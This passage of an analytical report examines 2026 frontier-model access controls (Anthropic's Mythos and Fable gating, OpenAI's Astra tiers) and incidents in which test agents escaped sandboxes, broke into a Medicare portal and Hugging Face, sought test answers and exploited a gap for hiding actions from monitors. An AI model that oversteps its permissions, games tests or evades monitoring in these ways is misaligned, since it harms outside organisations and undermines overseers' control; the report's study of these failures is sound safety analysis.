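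On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. It may have finished its testing in the meantime, but the change shows how much the timing depended on the company's own judgement. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for the filters in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, though the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

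Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If Fable's filters flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave its existing partners Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. The public therefore got most of a Mythos model's abilities after only nine weeks, but still did not have the abilities that had worried Anthropic.

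Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen identified only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

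By 27 June the government had let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). Both models were back by 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). The episode shows that one order can take a model away from every customer when a single company runs it, but this wouldn't work for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

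In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems to test their security. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and the US government helps review applicants.

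Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how the first two tiers affected another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in a test of ten simulated cyber operations with five attempts at each.

| Access | Attempts the filters interrupted | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified user | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

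The underlying model was the same each time, so the difference comes from the safeguards. This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards, while they work, can keep a model's impact far below what it is capable of. A real attacker would also try to disguise the requests, which is a harder test for the filters.

Access to Mythos had become much wider by early December. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals on a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, which included Mythos models, by proving their identity and describing their security work. Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. The higher tiers were open only to organisations, with at most 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Defense Access would require more secure logins from 15 December.

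Anthropic also loosened the filters on the public version. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. This could be true if the old filters mostly blocked harmless requests, as in the example of the million sessions.

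### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted features of its model more than the model itself. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a test built from public flaws, it found and exploited two flaws that were not public.

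OpenAI began the release two days later with organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for security work. Paying customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ordinary users could ask Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, its tier for defenders.

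In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters then check the requests that the model doesn't refuse. Refusals are stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

In November OpenAI offered an even stronger hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. More people had access to Daybreak by then, with thousands of security professionals taking part, but OpenAI limited the new model to the narrowest tier. NATO and several European cyber agencies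 also have access to OpenAI's security models, according to the company's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells access to verified customers has a commercial reason to keep some restrictions on access, because the restricted version is worth paying for, but also a reason to keep verifying more customers.

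### How long it takes others to catch up

A company's access controls cover only its own models, so they matter less once people can get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. AISI put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, but warned against generalising from that result.

Whether a few months is a long time depends on how fast the best models improve. If the length of task they can complete doubles every *d* months and open-weight models trail by *g* months, then the best models can complete tasks

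2^(*g*/*d*) times as long.

If open-weight models lag the best restricted models by four months, and the length of task that models can do doubles about every four months, the best restricted model can do tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight model can. A developer that restricts a model able to do 16-hour tasks can expect an open-weight model to do them four months later, when the best restricted model is doing 32-hour tasks. The table also includes METR's faster estimate of the doubling time, 89 days.

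| Lag | Lead if task length doubles every 4 months | Lead if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5.3 times |

On these assumptions, restricting access delays growth in task length but doesn't reduce its rate. Doubling every four months multiplies task length by 64 over two years. Someone limited to models four months behind would have 32 times the original task length by then, and would reach 64 times four months later.

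The calculation is rough because nobody measured these lags in task length, and an average lag may not predict the lag well for a particular model or dangerous skill. The lag could also grow if the companies that publish open-weight models fell behind or stopped publishing their best work. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, so not every petty criminal can use one that is widely available.

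Competition also shortens the time that access controls are effective, even if rival companies keep their weights private. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI restricted access to Astra, but once several companies have a capability, people can get it from whichever company restricts it least.

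### Copying answers and stealing weights

A rival developer can catch up faster through *distillation*, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model on them. This lets the rival skip some of the research that produced the stronger model. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way, and it worries that the copies could lack safeguards.

Restricting users makes copying harder because fewer people can collect answers. Filters that block answers about hacking also help, since a copier then learns little about it from the model. Fable also has a filter for distillation, and it sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. But these measures conflict with the aim of a wide release. A company that sells useful answers to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them are also using those answers to train a model, and a copier who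 gets only harmless answers may still produce a more generally capable model.

Stealing the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the original model immediately, instead of after a lag of months, and could run it without the developer's filters or identity checks. For restrictions on customers to be effective, developers therefore also need ordinary access controls on their own staff and computers. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.

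### What defenders can do with a few months

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the first of these gates, which Anthropic had justified as giving the software industry time to prepare. Although such a gate is temporary, even four months can give lasting protection. If a company fixes a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it, they can't use the model to exploit that flaw later.

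Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, and in June Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing them as the bottleneck. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after four months (about 17 weeks), a company that started with 1,000 flaws and fixed 50 a week would still have 150 open, and an attacker may need only one of them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

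Each stronger model may also find flaws that the last one missed. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that every round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results, Help Net Security reports, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the same browser. Defenders therefore need a head start with every new model. If they can fix each batch within the lag, they could stay ahead indefinitely; otherwise, unfixed flaws will pile up.

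A head start also helps only the defenders who get it. In June, Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Many others benefited indirectly because they use software that the members maintain. But according to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint doesn't show that those models match Astra, but access limits that slow defenders more than attackers could do more harm than good.

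Skeptics of these controls can accept that a delay of a few months is useful and still point out that the capability eventually spreads. An executive at the security company Arctic Wolf makes roughly this argument in SC Media's *OpenAI’s Astra restrictions are another warning shot for security teams*, warning that restricted access to Astra-level capabilities "will not last forever". She advises companies to prepare to detect and recover from attacks. Arctic Wolf sells that kind of protection, but the lag estimates support her premise.

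Restricting who may use a model can limit its impact for a few months, and its impact after that depends on how people used the time. This makes restrictions much more promising against hacking than against dangers without a quick fix. A software company can send out a fix within days of writing it. Anthropic's filters also cover most biology research, partly because a model might help a skilled user design a dangerous virus. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than four to seven months.

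## 2026: agents that exceeded their permissions, and what each side concluded

Restrictions on customers do not control the agents a developer runs in its own laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The argument for managing agents like employees starts from the premise that an AI system can have a large impact only if it has authority, and these incidents test that premise.

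### How long the incidents went unnoticed

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public; OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). From 9 to 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

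OpenAI noticed a later escape much sooner. On 20 September an agent got out of a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

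| Incident | Began | Developer identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | April at the earliest | By 30 July | Up to four months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | Minutes (alleged) |

The delays get shorter down the table, but four cases this different can't establish a trend. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the table can't include anything that such searches missed.

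All four delays were shorter than the 12 months that a typical workplace fraud lasted in ACFE's data. But an agent can do far more than a person in the same time. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the July attack. A person taking one action a minute would need about seven weeks of full-time work to do that many.

Some of the delay in Australia occurred after OpenAI had reported the breach. Its email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government's own systems had not detected the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

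### What the agents did and didn't damage

The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on the other models and data its customers use. The main harm was probably lost staff time. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California, the repairs occupied the security team for two weeks.

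In Australia, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Other recent Australian breaches have been much worse. For example, the breach at the prescription service MediSecure exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

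California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. The state also alleges that some groups of agents gained administrator rights over critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK points out that 80 losses of control don't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. But OpenAI itself has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

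### Access that nobody granted

These incidents show that an agent can reach things people have not allowed it to reach. When the Medicare portal refused the agent's requests, the agent, in Albanese's words, "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". This is like the accounts clerk breaking into the payroll office to get a figure missing from a report.

The Australian Medicare case did the least damage, but it is in one way the most worrying, because the agent was doing an ordinary office task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, so it is less surprising that they hacked something. The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards of a public model, but OpenAI had only asked it to research medical spending.

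So far, the incidents have not disproved the narrower claim that an AI system needs authority to have a *large* impact. Agents without permission caused some weeks of repairs and a political row. However, the damage may have been limited more by what the agents were looking for than by what they were able to do. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently looking for the answers to a test, while a criminal with the same access might have sought customers' data or a ransom.

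The developers had also granted more authority than they meant to. OpenAI chose to run a very large number of agents at once and to let them run code in an environment that turned out to be escapable. So people's decisions about authority still mattered a great deal, but the agents' actual limits were those their environment enforced.

### The case that alignment failed

AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incidents as failures of alignment. On this view, training rewarded the agents for completing tasks, and they completed them in ways nobody wanted. The instructions didn't mention Hugging Face, but that doesn't excuse the agents, because an employer can't list everything a clerk must not do, and most clerks don't need such a list.

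They expect the problem to get worse as agents become more capable. A better agent can find more ways around a barrier and may learn to hide its reasoning. If so, the same fault would do more damage and take longer to notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI thought its problem was "mostly prosaic" when it wasn't. The AI Futures Project had argued in 2025 that controlling AI systems would not be enough without aligning them.

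The number of companies involved gives this view some support. Google and Meta have also reported agents escaping from tests, according to The Indian Express' *AI's dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?*, so the cause probably isn't unique to OpenAI. But the four companies train their models in similar ways and compete to release them quickly, so they could share a fault in training, careless habits, or both.

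### The case that security failed

People who work in computer security have mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. They don't regard the incidents as a milestone in what AI can do. They think anyone who runs untrusted software should expect it to misbehave and design the environment it runs in accordingly.

According to California's account, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI on 27 June, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents were looking for weaknesses in their environment. The company thought this was part of the test and carried on. It paused the tests for repairs after a service failure on 4 July and resumed them three days later. By 9 July, agents had regained access to the internet. If this is accurate, OpenAI had 12 days' warning. Knight Capital's staff had also been warned, receiving 97 emails about their faulty router before the market opened.

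OpenAI's later changes also suggest that it had neglected familiar measures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays on whether or not anyone needs it. Reducing standing privileges applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

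Some critics think talk of rogue AI helps the companies avoid blame. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that discussing what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. It adds that a slowdown might suit companies preparing to go public. Those are good reasons to keep asking who ran the tests, but they have little bearing on whether the next agent will be harder to contain, since a company can profit from a true warning.

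OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers both misalignment and gaps in the company's safeguards.

### How the two explanations fit together

The two explanations are compatible, because an escape requires an agent that tries to get out and a barrier that fails to stop it. Write *n* for the number of runs, *a* for the share of runs in which an agent tries to get past its limits, and *f* for the share of those attempts that succeed. Then

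number of escapes = *n* × *a* × *f*.

Suppose a company carries out a billion runs, an agent tries to escape in one run out of 100,000 (*a*), and 1% of attempts get past the barriers (*f*). There would be 10,000 attempts and 100 escapes. Better alignment reduces *a*, better security reduces *f*, and halving either one halves the number of escapes. But if the company then carries out ten times as many runs, it needs to reduce *a* × *f* to a tenth to stay at 100 escapes.

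The formula doesn't account for agents sharing information with one another, which made July worse because one agent's success could help hundreds of others. More capable agents will probably raise *f* unless the barriers improve too. The main disagreement is about whether barriers can keep improving as fast as agents do.

Evidence from the autumn suggests that familiar precautions help a lot but aren't enough. The September escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its security, although the company seems to have noticed it almost immediately. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its improved defences, and some still broke out and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company fixed those flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily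 use while hiding from its monitors. Because OpenAI had told these agents to break out, the exercise measured *f* but not *a*.

In an external pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

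### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that staying in control of AI did not require drastic policies. In September 2026 they published an essay about the incidents that took a position between the two camps.

They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI failed to protect itself adequately. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and so would existing standards for organisational governance. But they don't think 30-year-old security practices are enough for agents. They argue that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem, and that people will manage it only if they invest enough in new methods, in turning research into usable tools, and in getting companies to use those tools.

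They agree with the safety researchers that this is urgent, but they would put additional funding into control rather than alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify each specific danger and defend against it. They now consider AI hacking an urgent danger because agents can do it by themselves. Neither alignment nor control helps when the user is the criminal, so they also want stronger defences for potential victims.

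Three of their views changed:

- They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, as opposed to after it has released it widely.
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents.
- They had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

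The first change undermines part of the argument for extending trust in stages. In that argument, the owners of a paperclip-stealing robot would catch it while the stakes were low, but this works only if a trial affects nobody except the people running it. In 2026, some trials harmed outsiders, who had never chosen whether to trust the agents.

The second change does more damage to the argument as a whole, because the case for bounded impact relies on people applying limits they already know how to apply. If a leading AI company with plenty of money and expert staff didn't apply them to its most capable agents, we should expect many ordinary firms to do worse. The surveys of idle agents with working credentials also support this expectation.

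Narayanan and Kapoor still think much of their original account has held up. They had predicted that danger from AI would grow continuously, giving people time to react, and they see the incidents as support for this. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether companies will change their behaviour in response, and they see this as a test of how useful their own approach is.

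This is a reasonable reading of the incidents that people detected. But the Medicare breach stayed hidden for weeks even though the agent apparently made no special effort to conceal it, and an agent that hid its actions well would not appear in the evidence. So the incidents support the claim that *some* warnings come early, but they are much weaker evidence that all of them will.

### Withdrawing trust

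Mistakes with agents are much less dangerous if institutions can take authority back after a bad experience. The incidents tested whether institutions can do this, and OpenAI did withdraw some authority from its own models.

| What OpenAI did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| Delayed its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
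| Paused training and internal use of its most capable models after the September escape | 11 days |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor released about seven weeks later |
| Removed internet access from models in training | Training resumed without it on 1 October |

OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A company that regarded the incidents only as a publicity problem would probably have chosen less burdensome measures.

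OpenAI decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, a very capable model, because it couldn't rely on the model to respect limits. A firm might reject a job applicant for the same reason. In late September, OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

Executives also called for the whole industry to slow down. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk agreed with Amodei,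 while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against slowing down.

Governments responded more slowly. Australia set up a taskforce and planned to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and California went to court.

### What had resumed by December

OpenAI soon restarted most of what it had stopped. The company says the September pause lasted 11 days, while California says five, apparently because the state counts from the public announcement on 25 September rather than from the escape on the 20th. Either way, the pause was much shorter than the time OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done in Australia.

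OpenAI's rules for halting suspicious activity may not have worked as planned either. In August, the company said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within another 30. If California is right that the September run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape, that was roughly twice as long as those targets allow.

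On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It again reached the company's Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Seven weeks may have been enough to correct the faults that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI set the standard, judged whether the new model met it, and stood to gain if it did.

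The commercial pressure was strong. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic also released a new model, Fable 5.2, before its shares went on sale on 19 November, a little over two months after Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI had by then let in outside evaluators, whom Mowshowitz described as "somewhat embedded".

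Amodei's position isn't necessarily hypocritical. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals without slowing the industry much, which is why he asked for coordination. But Anthropic and OpenAI made a voluntary commitment that each could keep without the other's cooperation, and it didn't oblige either company to delay a model.

Removing internet access may matter more than the pauses. A pause by itself limits a model only until it ends, but OpenAI's models resumed training with less access than before. This suggests that institutions can withdraw trust from AI quickly, and that they are much more willing to remove a particular kind of access than to stop work for long.

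### Who should pay

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this clear. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking to hold it liable under existing law for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Bonta argues that users, other platforms and public bodies shouldn't have to bear the cost of containing attacks by agents.

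The simplest argument for liability is fairness, because Hugging Face did not choose OpenAI's safeguards and could not refuse the risk. Liability also has a precedent, since courts in many countries make employers pay for harm that staff cause in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employer had forbidden what they did. An agent that breaks into a website to finish a task for its developer resembles an overzealous employee more than one who steals for personal gain.

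Liability would also restore some of the deterrence that is lost when an agent does a clerk's job. As in the earlier example of a $9 check, it would give a firm a reason to keep checking even if its rivals don't.

How strong that reason is depends on the size of the penalties. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its August rate of over $40 billion a year. If each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face counted separately, it would be $88 million, still less than a day's revenue. The state is also asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, and changing how the company runs its tests could cost it far more than the penalties.

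One objection is that liability can't make companies use methods that don't exist. Its effect would depend on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might well have to pay. But a company that used every known method and still lost control of a more capable agent might owe nothing, and the victim would bear the cost. Under strict liability, the company would pay in both cases, even for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent. That would give it a reason to develop better methods, or to run fewer dangerous tests until it had them.

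Victims may share some responsibility too. The Medicare portal was an outdated system, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one. A company might reasonably object to paying the whole cost of a breach that stronger security would have stopped, although weak security doesn't usually excuse an intruder. In these incidents the developer was also the operator. When a customer runs the agent, it is harder to say who should pay, because the developer, the customer and the person who wrote the instructions could each blame the others.

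The most serious objection to liability may be that it punishes companies for reporting their own incidents. Nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI searched its records and reported it. If such reports lead mainly to lawsuits, other companies may decide not to search so thoroughly. But companies already have reasons to keep quiet, and California's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too few incidents. A law could reduce the problem by penalizing concealed incidents much more heavily than promptly reported ones.
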